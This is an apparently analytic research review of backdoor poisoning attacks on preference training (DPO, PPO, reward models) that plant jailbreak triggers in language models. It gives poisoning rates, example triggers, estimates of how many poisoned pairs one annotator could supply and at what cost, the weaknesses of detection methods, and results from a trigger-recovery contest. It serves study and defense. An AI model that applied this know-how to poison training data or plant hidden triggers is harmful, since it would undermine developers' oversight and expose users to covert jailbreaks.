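One attack on Llama-2-7B resembled a jailbreak, in that its trigger was meant to make answers less harmless. With the trigger, the harmlessness score fell by 22.7 points under DPO and by 15.9 under IPO, the most resistant of the five algorithms tested. The other three were in between. IPO's fixed target may help, because the DPO loss always rewards a wider gap between the two answers, while IPO penalizes a gap that grows too wide. IPO's drawback was that, in the matching attack on helpfulness, the model's score without the trigger differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

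One of the other algorithms, rDPO, corrects the loss for mislabelled pairs, but its score still fell by 19.4 points. The correction assumes that errors are spread randomly across the data, which is false when an attacker flips only the pairs with a trigger.

### A preference learned but only partly expressed

A model can learn the attacker's preference and still rarely act on it. The clearest measurement comes from the attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that taught Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B a negative view of AI through one epoch of DPO each. The trigger was the topic of AI itself, and the rejected answer in each poisoned pair gave similar information without the opinion.

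| Model | Poisoned pairs with chosen answer more likely, before | After | Negative answers to new AI prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

The relative form of the DPO loss allows such a gap. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer from −60 to −65 and that of the rejected answer from −40 to −70. The policy now ranks the chosen answer higher, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08, but the policy is less likely to write the chosen answer than before. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. This could not happen with SFT, because its loss falls only when the target answer becomes more likely.

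Memorization could also contribute. The near-perfect figures come from pairs the models had trained on and the low ones from new prompts, so a model might have learned to rank those particular answers without learning the general rule. Rafailov and colleagues had left open how well a DPO policy generalizes to unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained against an explicit reward model. The measurements above don't separate the two causes.

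*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports a similarly weak result for an attack that planted false knowledge through user feedback. After DPO on 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, the planted content appeared in only 5% of open-ended answers.

A learned preference for jailbroken answers may carry over to a model's behaviour more easily than one for an opinion or a false fact. When DPO makes neutral answers about AI less likely, probability can shift to many other neutral answers. When it makes refusals less likely after a trigger, much of the probability can shift only to replies that comply, are evasive or are meaningless. The GPT-4 ratings above 4 that Pathmanathan and colleagues recorded were for answers the models wrote to test prompts, so the learned preference did affect the models' behaviour in their experiments.

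## Poisoning two training stages at once

Under PPO, a poisoned reward model can only reward harmful answers that the policy already writes. An attacker who also poisoned the supervised stage could make such answers common before PPO began. Sanderson and colleagues tested this combination in June 2026. Under PPO, the attack worked only when both stages were poisoned. Under DPO, flipped pairs worked alone, and adding a small number of poisoned supervised examples reduced the number of flipped pairs needed. The PPO result conflicts with a remark in the 2023 study that the attack on PPO doesn't need a poisoned supervised stage.

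### How the attacks were set up

The models were Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model on 24,500 supervised examples, of which 20,000 were general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and 4,500 were harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a refusal example, they added "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

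The researchers then trained the models on harmless-base, using either DPO or a reward model and PPO. At this stage they added the same sentence to randomly chosen prompts and swapped the labels, as in the 2023 study. One per cent of harmless-base is about 425 pairs, while one per cent of the refusals is only 45 examples.

To measure ASR, the researchers read each model's answers to 250 harmful requests held out from the refusal data. They counted nonsense as non-compliant and a bare offer to help as compliant. Because ASR does not distinguish a bare offer from a detailed plan, they also reported clean reward scores.

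### Clean preference training hides the supervised backdoor

After the supervised stage, models with 2% of the refusals poisoned complied with over 90% of requests containing the trigger and almost none without it. PPO on clean data then brought the attack success rate close to zero at every model size. DPO on clean data did the same for models with a supervised poisoning rate of 0.5%, and for Qwen3 1.7B even at 4%, or 180 examples.

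The supervised data would be harmless only if the preference data was clean too, but a developer who tested only the finished model would conclude that the supervised data was harmless.

### Adding flipped pairs under DPO

The table gives the published results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO. The counts follow from the sizes of the datasets.

| Refusals poisoned | Pairs flipped (harmless-base) | Examples altered in total | ASR |
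|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4% (180) | none | up to 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (about 638) | about 638 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (about 851) | about 851 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | about 302 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | about 447 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues argue that each attacker looks negligible when tested alone, and call this the "single-attacker illusion". The name doesn't fit DPO well, since 638 flipped pairs were enough for an attack success rate of 92.8% even with a clean supervised stage. Those pairs were chosen at random, and the model trained on them for one epoch. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 4% of the data when they chose pairs at random, but they used different models and trained only a small set of added weights, while the newer DPO runs updated the whole model.

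The combined attack alters fewer examples than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper treats poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs as equivalent to poisoning 1.5% of the pairs, but the combined attack alters about 447 examples and the single attack about 638. The paper also describes poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs as a larger budget that achieves less, but this alters fewer examples than the first combination.

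Whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more to an attacker depends on the attacker's constraints. Writing a harmful answer for the supervised stage takes more access than swapping the two labels in a preference pair, so 22 poisoned refusals may be harder to insert than 200 flipped pairs.

### Adding flipped pairs under PPO

PPO resisted the attack more strongly. With a clean supervised stage, flipping 5% of the pairs in harmless-base (about 2,127) gave an ASR near zero, although the 2023 backdoor had appeared at that poisoning rate. When the researchers also poisoned 2% of the refusals, the attack succeeded on every model except Qwen3 1.7B.

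On Llama-3 8B, the clean reward scores with and without the trigger separated only when both stages contained poison. About 22 poisoned refusals were enough to produce the separation when 5% of the reward data was poisoned. Additional supervised poison made the triggered answers more harmful, even where the ASR was similar. (The paper's caption assigns the full grid of PPO success rates to Qwen3 1.7B. The text describes that model as entirely resistant, so the grid probably belongs to a larger one.)

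Qwen3 1.7B still showed no backdoor when the researchers poisoned 10% of the reward data and 2% of the refusals. They attribute this to a capacity threshold, a minimum model size below which the combined attack fails. But the same model easily learned the backdoor through DPO, so it was large enough to hold one. The obstacle could be the reward model or PPO. The paper doesn't report how accurately the poisoned reward models ranked pairs when the trigger was present, which would help to show which of the two it was.

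The researchers also ran supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in sequence on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 5% of the reward data poisoned throughout. A clean DPO stage suppressed the backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. When the DPO data was poisoned, the backdoor persisted into PPO, whether or not the supervised data was also poisoned.

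### The starting chance of a harmful answer

The odds formula from the discussion of the KL penalty accounts for most of this pattern. Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, so the final odds depend on both the starting odds and the reward gap $\Delta$. Poisoning the supervised data raises the starting odds, and flipping preference pairs turns the reward gap in favour of harmful answers.

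Suppose that the ratio $\Delta/\beta$ is 6 with poisoned preference data and −6 with clean data, and that a model with refusal training has a 0.01% chance of answering a triggered request harmfully. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Supervised stage | Preference data | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.01% | 4% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 90% | 2% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 90% | over 99.9% |

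Each attack alone appears to fail in this example, although each shifts the odds considerably. The supervised poison doesn't need to be strong. Poisoned preference data would raise a starting chance of 5% to about 95%, which may be why 22 poisoned refusals were enough on Llama-3 8B.

Sanderson and colleagues describe the two contributions as additive under DPO and complementary under PPO. The formula adds them in both cases, but as log-odds instead of percentages. Contributions that add this way can look complementary when neither is large enough by itself to make compliance likely.

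PPO can also only reinforce harmful answers that the policy writes during training. If the chance of a harmful answer starts at 0.01%, a policy that saw 2,127 triggered prompts once each would write about 0.2 harmful answers on average, so it would most likely write none. DPO doesn't need the policy to write them, which is a good reason why its flipped pairs could work alone.

However, DPO and PPO are hard to compare directly because their training settings differed. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. In the formula, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 22,000 at the lower value and by 28 at the higher one. A weaker penalty might have let the reward poison work alone on some PPO models. The researchers also trained the PPO policies through a limited set of added weights, with a higher learning rate to compensate.

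Other attacks support the role of the starting chance. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tested RankPoison, the attack that makes answers longer. Their supervised data was clean. They flipped labels in 5% of the reward data, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer, and then ran PPO. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a clean model. Every policy already writes answers of varying length, so PPO had longer ones to reward from the beginning. A model trained to refuse offers far fewer examples of compliance. (At 1% the length attack failed too, so a common behaviour is not sufficient by itself.)

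Baumgärtner and colleagues found the same dependence when they ranked their poisoned models' answers with a clean reward model, which selected few answers containing the planted opinion until a majority of the samples contained it. They therefore suggested taking the supervised data and the reward data from different sources. The PPO results of 2026 support that defence, but it would not stop an attack on DPO that poisons only the preference data.

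Theoretical results only partly support the argument above. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived bounds on how many samples an attacker must add to steer a model to a chosen policy. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the bounds depend on $\beta$ and on the gap between the chosen policy and the starting one, as the argument would suggest. But their results also suggest that when this gap is large, DPO stays closer to the starting policy under attack than RLHF does, whereas the experiments found DPO easier to poison. The proofs assume that the attacker can construct almost any pair and that the learner reaches the optimum, so they don't account for PPO's difficulty in finding harmful answers.

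### Two attackers with different triggers

The successful combinations used the same trigger in both stages. In another test on Llama-3 8B, Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other. One poisoned 1% of the refusals, and the other used a different trigger to poison 1% of the DPO pairs or 3% of the reward model's pairs.

After DPO, the average clean reward score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the supervised attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's trigger. Prompts with both triggers scored about the same as those with only the DPO trigger. The supervised attacker thus gained little from the DPO attacker's poisoning, which appeared to be effective on its own.

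After PPO, the supervised attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the reward attacker's trigger had almost none. This fits the starting-chance explanation, because poisoning the supervised data with one trigger does little to make harmful answers common after a different trigger. The test isn't a strong one, since the researchers poisoned 3% of the reward data here and 5% in the combinations that worked. Still, the danger they describe seems to come mainly from one attacker with access to both stages, or from attackers who agree on a trigger.

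One annotator can have that access without trying, as in the 2023 pipeline, where every flipped pair entered both stages.

### The conflict with the 2023 study

Rando and Tramèr make their claim about clean supervised data in a footnote, without figures or a poison rate. Sanderson and colleagues' near-zero result at 5% contradicts the footnote if it refers to the same rate. The experiments differ in several ways:

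| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Llama-3 8B; Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
| Trigger | "SUDO" | an ordinary sentence |
| Supervised data | chosen answers from Anthropic's conversations | general instructions and 4,500 refusals |
| Test prompts | 224 from harmless-base | 250 from the refusal collection |
| Measure | clean reward score | ASR and clean reward score |

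The refusal training is the most likely cause. Since many of the chosen answers in harmless-base are harmful, a LLaMA-2 model trained on them would often answer harmful requests even if nobody had poisoned it. PPO would then have had many harmful answers to reward after "SUDO". A model trained on 4,500 explicit refusals would give far fewer. If this is right, both findings can be true, and the later one is more relevant to developers who teach refusals before they collect comparisons.

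The choice of measure can't explain the conflict, because the clean reward scores on Llama-3 8B also stayed close together unless both stages were poisoned. The trigger might matter, since "SUDO" worked far better than an everyday question in one of Fu and colleagues' DPO attacks. But the ordinary sentence used as a trigger in the 2026 experiments worked well under DPO, so models could learn it.

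The test prompts may have put the reward attack at a disadvantage. Its triggered prompts were conversations from harmless-base, while the test requests resembled the supervised refusal examples, the same kind of request on which a supervised attacker trained the backdoor. DPO attacks succeeded despite the same mismatch, so it can't be the full explanation, but it could matter more under PPO, where backdoors have generalized poorly to new topics.

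The footnote could also refer to a higher poisoning rate. In 2023, 5% was barely enough even with the poisoned supervised data. If clean supervised data raised the threshold slightly, the attack would fail at 5% but might still work at 10%. The 2026 paper reports no rate above 5% for poisoned reward data alone.

A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers could fine-tune LLaMA-2 7B on either the Anthropic conversations or explicit refusals, with and without poisoned examples, then run PPO on all four versions against the same reward models, poisoned at 5% and 10%. They would keep the trigger, KL weight and test prompts fixed. Before PPO, they would sample several thousand answers to triggered requests from each version and count the harmful ones. If the unpoisoned conversation model acquired the backdoor and the unpoisoned refusal model didn't, the likely reason would be the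 difference in how often they gave harmful answers before PPO. If neither acquired it, the footnote would be wrong at those poisoning rates.

### Suppressed or removed?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the supervised backdoor without eliminating it, but most of their evidence doesn't test this. The two-stage experiments used either clean or poisoned preference data, and the poisoned data kept the backdoor from fading rather than reviving one that had already faded. Only the three-stage run, with clean DPO in the middle, tested revival, and the backdoor did not return. DPO may have removed it, or poisoning the reward model may have been too weak to bring it back.

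It is also not obvious why clean preference data should weaken the backdoor, since none of its prompts contain the trigger. In the reward model, honest pairs barely changed the trigger's effect, but the same training included flipped pairs that kept renewing it. Here all the poisoned examples come before the clean data, and Souly and colleagues also saw clean data weaken a backdoor in that order. Cao and colleagues found that a model processes plain requests and requests with a short trigger similarly, which may also help clean data weaken the backdoor.

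Later training has had mixed effects on other backdoors. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on their poisoned models, and 50 to 100 examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably. In Pythia-6.9B, the ASR fell to near zero. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning examples used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran two epochs of clean DPO on 10,000 pairs. The attack still succeeded more than half the time. Those pairs compared correct and incorrect mathematics, whereas harmless-base trains a model on the behaviour that a jailbreak backdoor reverses. Clean preference data may need to cover the planted behaviour to suppress it.

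Backdoors planted during a model's initial training can also last. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested four kinds of attack, and three measurably persisted through clean supervised training and DPO when 0.1% of the initial training text was poisoned.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied the question more directly. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents that made them, for example, transfer money when they encountered an address in a certain range. Then, acting as a defender who didn't know the trigger, they installed a second backdoor and trained the model to ignore it, hoping the original would disappear too.

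Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In the others, the original remained fully or partly intact, or began to trigger the second backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained.

The researchers also examined one of the cleaned models with a method that estimates which words each layer's activity makes more likely. The model now behaved normally when it encountered the original trigger, but words associated with the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers, so some recognition of it remained. This supports the idea that the cleaning suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it, though one visualisation can't show how easily the behaviour would come back.

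Researchers could directly test whether clean DPO fully removes a supervised backdoor by taking a model whose backdoor had faded under clean DPO and one that had never been poisoned, then training both on the same few triggered examples. If the formerly poisoned model learned the backdoor faster, some of it had remained after the clean training. Sanderson and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

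### Rewards without preference labels

Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the form they consider, a program checks the answers, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the correct one, so there are no preference labels to flip. The protection comes from the automatic check, not from GRPO itself, which can also train against a reward model.

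Other parts of the data remain open to attack. *Backdoors in RLVR* describes how about 200 poisoned prompts planted a jailbreak backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards by making the reward also depend on answering a harmful request.

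## Could one annotator supply enough poisoned pairs?

In Anthropic's 2022 project, one busy worker could probably have supplied several hundred poisoned pairs. That is more than the 212 that reversed most of the reward model's rankings, but far fewer than the 2,127 that the PPO attack needed.

### How Anthropic's workers produced the data

Bai and colleagues hired US workers through Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task. They vetted only the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, judging them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. From this they built a group of about 30 "select" workers, whom they messaged daily. They banned a few people whose work was very poor. A second, less regular group from Mechanical Turk mainly did the red-team tasks, in which workers try to provoke harmful answers.

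The red-team tasks, which produced harmless-base, had a larger workforce. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 324 workers and 38,961 conversations. Around 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the conversations.

Each worker wrote messages and ranked the two answers to each one. Nobody filtered workers by their rankings. When the researchers later ranked about 320 pairs, they agreed with the workers 63% of the time.

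### One worker's reach

The table applies these shares to the 42,537 training pairs in harmless-base.

| Average worker among | Share of the data | Pairs | Compared with 212 (0.5%) | Compared with 2,127 (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 50 busiest red-team workers | 1.6% | about 680 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| the 20 busiest workers overall | 4% | about 1,700 | 8 times | 80% |
| the other 274 red-team workers | 0.07% | about 31 | 15% | 1.5% |

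The first row is probably the best guide, because the group of 20 also worked on the helpfulness data. But using it means assuming that work on harmless-base was spread like red-team work in general. Averages also don't show how much the busiest people did. A worker three times as productive as the average member of the 50 would have reached 5% alone.

An attacker with 680 pairs would have had slightly more than the 638 random flips Sanderson and colleagues used to reach a 92.8% attack success rate under DPO on a small model. To plant the backdoor through PPO, about three such workers would have had to agree on a trigger and poison every pair they submitted.

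Ganguli and colleagues paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a task of five conversations, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour. At four comparisons per conversation, an attacker would have needed under six hours to supply 212 poisoned pairs and about 53 hours to supply 2,127. The attacker would have earned roughly $800 to $1,000 for the larger set.

Those times are optimistic, because the interface continued each conversation with the answer the worker selected. Honest workers selected the more harmful answer, so their conversations became more harmful. An attacker would have had to select the milder one, steering the conversation away from the harmful answers the attack needs. Rando and Tramèr avoided this problem by swapping labels in conversations that honest workers had already finished.

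### Splitting and repeating the rankings

The attack assumes that whoever writes the trigger also labels the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one annotator could write the prompt and another rank the answers, but they did not test this.

Assigning pairs to annotators at random should help a great deal. Suppose an attacker writes 5% of the prompts and ranks a random 5% of all pairs. The attacker would then rank the answers to only about 106 of the 2,127 triggered prompts, and honest workers would rank the rest. The reward model would therefore train on honest labels for triggered prompts, which never happened in the experiments. If honest workers choose the harmless answer 73% of the time, as in the simplified example earlier, the attacker would have to rank almost a third of the triggered pairs to bring the overall share of harmless choices on those pairs down to half.

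The attack also assumes that one false label is enough to poison a pair. A developer can counter this by having several people rank each pair, but disagreement among honest workers weakens that defence. If each honest worker independently picks the harmless answer at the same 73% rate, a majority of three picks it 82% of the time. If an attacker replaces one of the three, the figure falls to 53%, so the trigger would nearly erase the reward model's preference without reversing it. With one attacker among five workers the figure is 70%, but the developer pays for five times as many rankings.

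Ganguli and colleagues measured how much people disagree on a related question, how far a worker had succeeded in provoking a model. Three reviewers rated 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

A cheaper option is to repeat only a sample of the pairs and compute each worker's agreement rate. This would challenge the assumption that sabotage can't be distinguished from honest mistakes. Someone who reversed every label would agree with a second ranker about 37% of the time instead of 63%, and 50 repeated pairs would usually reveal a gap that large. But a worker who reversed only 212 of 680 labels would agree about 55% of the time. Distinguishing that from an honest 63% would take a few hundred repeats per worker, and variation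 among honest workers would make it harder.

The available evidence suggests that this check works poorly. Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations and found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult subjects got lower scores because the answers were harder to choose between. The researchers also tried judging workers by their performance as reviewers, but the results agreed poorly with their own spot-checks. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists systematic differences between annotators as an ordinary source of noise, so a low score may only mean that a worker has unusual views.

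### Searching for the trigger

Rando and Tramèr's attack also assumes that nobody looks for repeated strings. A developer could have a second ranker or a trusted model check the labels, then look for strings that are unusually common in pairs whose labels were disputed.

This should work very well for a fixed trigger. If 27% of honest labels are disputed, about 57 of 212 pairs containing an innocent phrase would be disputed. Flipping the labels on randomly chosen pairs reverses the proportions, so about 155 of the 212 pairs containing "SUDO" would be disputed. The difference is about 15 standard deviations, which would stand out even in a search through hundreds of thousands of strings. About two dozen flipped pairs would be enough to produce a difference of five standard deviations.

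This is only a calculation, as none of the experiments described so far ran such a search. In practice, the search would also find innocent strings, so someone would have to review the results. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, found workers who reused one template, asking for insulting terms for one group after another, because they earned more by working faster. A search for exact strings could also miss a trigger that varies in wording, like those in *GREAT*, or one that consists of a topic.

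### Anomaly detection and a trusted reward model

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three more general kinds of anomaly detection on models trained on the harmless-base dataset with 5% of its data poisoned. These methods, developed mostly for image classifiers, are meant to detect poisoned examples by their effect inside a model.

One detection method uses the model's internal representation of each pair and flags the pairs that lie furthest along the main direction of variation, but it did not separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. A second method groups pairs by the gradients they produce in the last layer. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained one to five pairs each, which is too few to matter.

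The third defense removes the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, because false labels should be hard to fit. It missed most of the poisoned pairs, whether the attacker had chosen them at random or for their influence. Removing the 10% with the *lowest* loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by DPO score, but few of the random ones. Even catching 60% may not be enough, because the remaining 40% would be about 850 pairs, or 2% of the data, and 1% had been enough to poison the same model with pairs chosen this way.

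The loss filter probably failed because the model had trained on the poisoned data. Once it had learned the trigger, it could easily fit the flipped labels. A reward model trained only on trusted data would not have learned the trigger. Its scores should contradict the labels most strongly on the pairs that make the DPO attack efficient, because the attacker picks the pairs on which a clean model is most confident. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test such a filter.

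Even a trusted model can't remove random flips by checking the data pair by pair. If 0.5% of harmless-base were poisoned and the model were right 73% of the time, it would flag about 11,400 honest pairs and 155 flipped ones. Deleting them all would discard more than a quarter of the dataset and still leave 57 flipped pairs. The flags become useful when the developer counts them by worker or by string.

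Other work also suggests caution about general filters. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack by Wu and colleagues that got past conventional defences with only 0.3% of preference labels flipped. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical detectors on poisoned preferences for image generators, and at least one of them flagged poisoned pairs less often than clean ones. That attack altered the images and had no fixed string for a detector to find.

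### Fresh prompts for reinforcement learning

The attack assumes that the developer trains the policy on prompts the annotators wrote, an assumption Rando and Tramèr call crucial. If the developer uses other prompts, the policy is never trained on the trigger. Their 2023 study did not test this directly. The closest evidence is the murder-only attack, in which the policy learned to comply mostly with requests about murder, the subject of its triggered training prompts.

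Using fresh prompts requires few resources and no judgement about who is honest. It doesn't help with DPO, which has no separate set of prompts, and it moves the risk elsewhere if the fresh prompts come from the public.

### How laboratories collect preferences now

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human feedback for helpfulness but replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments. An annotator who still wrote harmful prompts in such a system could add a trigger to them but could not swap the labels.

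People are still involved, though. According to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". This is similar to the work annotators did in 2022. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a list of sources that includes labelling services, paid contractors, users who opted in and data generated inside the company. Neither document gives proportions, and there appears to be no public figure for how many of the judgements now come from AI.

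Annotation workforces have grown. Business Insider reported that about 1,000 software engineers, hired through Snorkel AI, were giving feedback on Anthropic's coding tool. If the work were spread evenly, each would supply 0.1% of the feedback. A bigger workforce makes it much harder for one annotator to supply 5% of the data, but it protects less if the attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share. Whether it does is still unknown for reward models and PPO.

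Annotation work has also changed in ways that may help an attacker. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes Mercor, a data company with about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. On one project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Workers who write ideal answers can do more than rank a model's outputs, and in supervised fine-tuning, 100 or fewer poisoned examples have been enough.

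Mercor's arrangements also make an attack harder. Other workers reviewed the finished tasks, and the worker at the centre of the article had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Managers called the customer only "the client", so an attacker might not know which chatbot to try the trigger on. The company paused her project two days after she began and then cancelled it, which would have ended most attacks early.

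Users also supply feedback, and they don't need to be hired. *LLM Hypnosis* describes an attacker who can't write the model's answers, so asks it to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then upvotes the false one. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, a 7-billion-parameter model chose fake financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The attack usually failed to plant false facts or news in open-ended answers. A jailbreak version would face a further difficulty, since a model trained to refuse would often refuse the coin flip as well.

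### Reported failures, and whether anyone has done this

Data contractors have had serious quality problems. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reported that contributors flooded a Scale AI programme for Google with gibberish, wrong information and GPT-generated text over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was supposed to employ experts. Scale AI disputed the story. Its spokesperson, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), said the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. If so, the safeguards removed spam only after many unsuitable people had joined the programme.

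More recently, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do their work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. But a check for machine-written text would not necessarily catch a person who writes their own prompts and reverses the rankings.

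No real attack of this kind appears to be publicly known. Rando and Tramèr simulated their attack on a finished dataset, and the reported failures involve people saving effort and show no sign of a planted trigger. This lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoored model would behave normally for anyone who didn't know the trigger.

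## The 2024 contest to find five hidden triggers

A developer who still has the poisoned training data can search it for a suspicious string, but someone who has only the finished model must find the trigger by experimenting. In 2024, Rando and Tramèr's group, SPY Lab, ran a contest alongside SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, to see how well outsiders could do this. According to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), 12 teams submitted valid entries for five backdoored chat models. One entrant found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. The winning team found none exactly, but its strings made the models almost as harmful as the planted triggers did.

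### What the entrants had

The organisers used the 2023 method to train five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, each with a different trigger. They poisoned 25% of the training data, about 10,500 of 42,000 pairs, to make every backdoor strong. The triggers varied in length, readability and the kinds of characters they used, so that a method tuned to one property would not find them all. For models 1 to 5 in order, the triggers were `CalatheaOrnata`, a run of digits and punctuation marks, `SpyL4bb`, `ILoveAppleJuice` and `GlobalWarmingIsReal!`.

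Entrants received all five models, 42,000 training entries from harmless-base and another 500 for checking their results. The released entries presumably did not contain the triggers, since otherwise entrants could have found them at once by counting repeated endings. The organisers also supplied a clean reward model and code that ran a chat model with a candidate string and scored its answers.

A submitted string had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. It could not contain an instruction or make the model repeat the same harmful text for every question. Without these two rules, a team could have lowered its score by telling the model to be offensive. Teams also could not use additional datasets. The three best teams shared $7,000 in prizes.

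### How the organisers scored the strings

The organisers added each submitted string to about 2,300 private test prompts and had the corresponding model answer them. The clean reward model scored the answers. A team's result was the sum of its five average scores:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{D}} r_\phi\big(p,\; \pi_j(p + t_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test prompts, $\pi_j$ is model $j$ and $t_j$ is the string the team submitted for it. As in the 2023 study, the reward model received each prompt without the added string, and lower scores meant more harmful answers. The organisers did not report attack success rates.

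The five models' average scores summed to 12.0 with no string added and −37.7 with the planted triggers. Some of that reduction was easy to achieve. When the organisers tried random strings on the 500 public prompts, the total fell from 12.6 to 4.2, with model 1 accounting for 3.3 points of the drop. One team scored 4.0 by submitting a repeated syllable for model 1 and runs of padding tokens for the other four.

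### The results

The table shows the average score for each model. It includes the fifth-placed team, A_struggling_day, because of its result on model 4.

| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.02 | −7.14 | −5.88 | −5.18 | −7.52 | −37.7 |
| TML (1st) | −6.98 | −6.97 | −5.65 | −7.09 | −6.73 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (2nd) | −5.77 | −6.48 | −4.94 | −5.18 | −7.33 | −29.7 |
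| Cod (3rd) | −6.09 | −5.05 | −4.75 | −4.86 | 0.30 | −20.4 |
| A_struggling_day (5th) | −6.04 | −1.85 | −3.74 | −6.02 | −1.23 | −18.9 |
| No trigger | 2.74 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 12.0 |

The planted triggers lowered the total by 49.8 points. TML achieved 91% of that drop, Mitka 84% and Cod 65%. Four of the 12 teams did about as well as random strings or worse.

No team came close to matching the planted trigger on model 1, which had the strongest backdoor of the five. TML's string fell five points short there, but on the other four models its strings came within 0.8 points of the planted triggers or beat them.

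Two submissions produced worse answers than the planted trigger, both on model 4. Rando and colleagues count only TML's, but their leaderboard also shows A_struggling_day scoring −6.02, against −5.18 for the planted string. Their claim that planted backdoors are a strong upper bound on a model's undesired behaviour is therefore too strong a conclusion from these results. Two teams exceeded that bound on model 4, and a dozen short searches can't establish that no worse string exists for the other four models.

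### Comparing the five models

The two best entries both began with the idea that training had changed the trigger tokens' embeddings unusually much. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers. All five models started from the same LLaMA-2 model, so their embeddings were identical before training. Training changes a token's embedding when the token appears in the text, and the trigger tokens appeared unusually often in the poisoned data.

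TML, a team from the Swiss university EPFL, measured the distance between each token's embeddings in two models:

$$d_i^{\,rs} = \lVert v_i^{\,r} - v_i^{\,s} \rVert_2$$

Here $v_i^{\,r}$ and $v_i^{\,s}$ are the embeddings of token $i$ in models $r$ and $s$. A large distance does not show which model moved the token, so TML compared each model with all four others. To find candidates for model 5, for example, the team listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances between models 5 and 1. It did the same for model 5 against models 2, 3 and 4, then kept only the tokens on all four lists. Tokens from model 5's own trigger should appear on every list, while a token from model 1's trigger would be high on the first list but there is no particular reason for it to appear on the others.

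This left between 33 and 62 candidates for each of models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. The overlap was not a coincidence, because four unrelated lists of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001 would almost never have a token in common. But most of the candidates can't have been trigger tokens, because a trigger had at most 15 tokens. Anything else that made one model's embeddings move differently from the others' would also put tokens on all four lists. Perhaps model 1 had more candidates because its embeddings had moved further in general.

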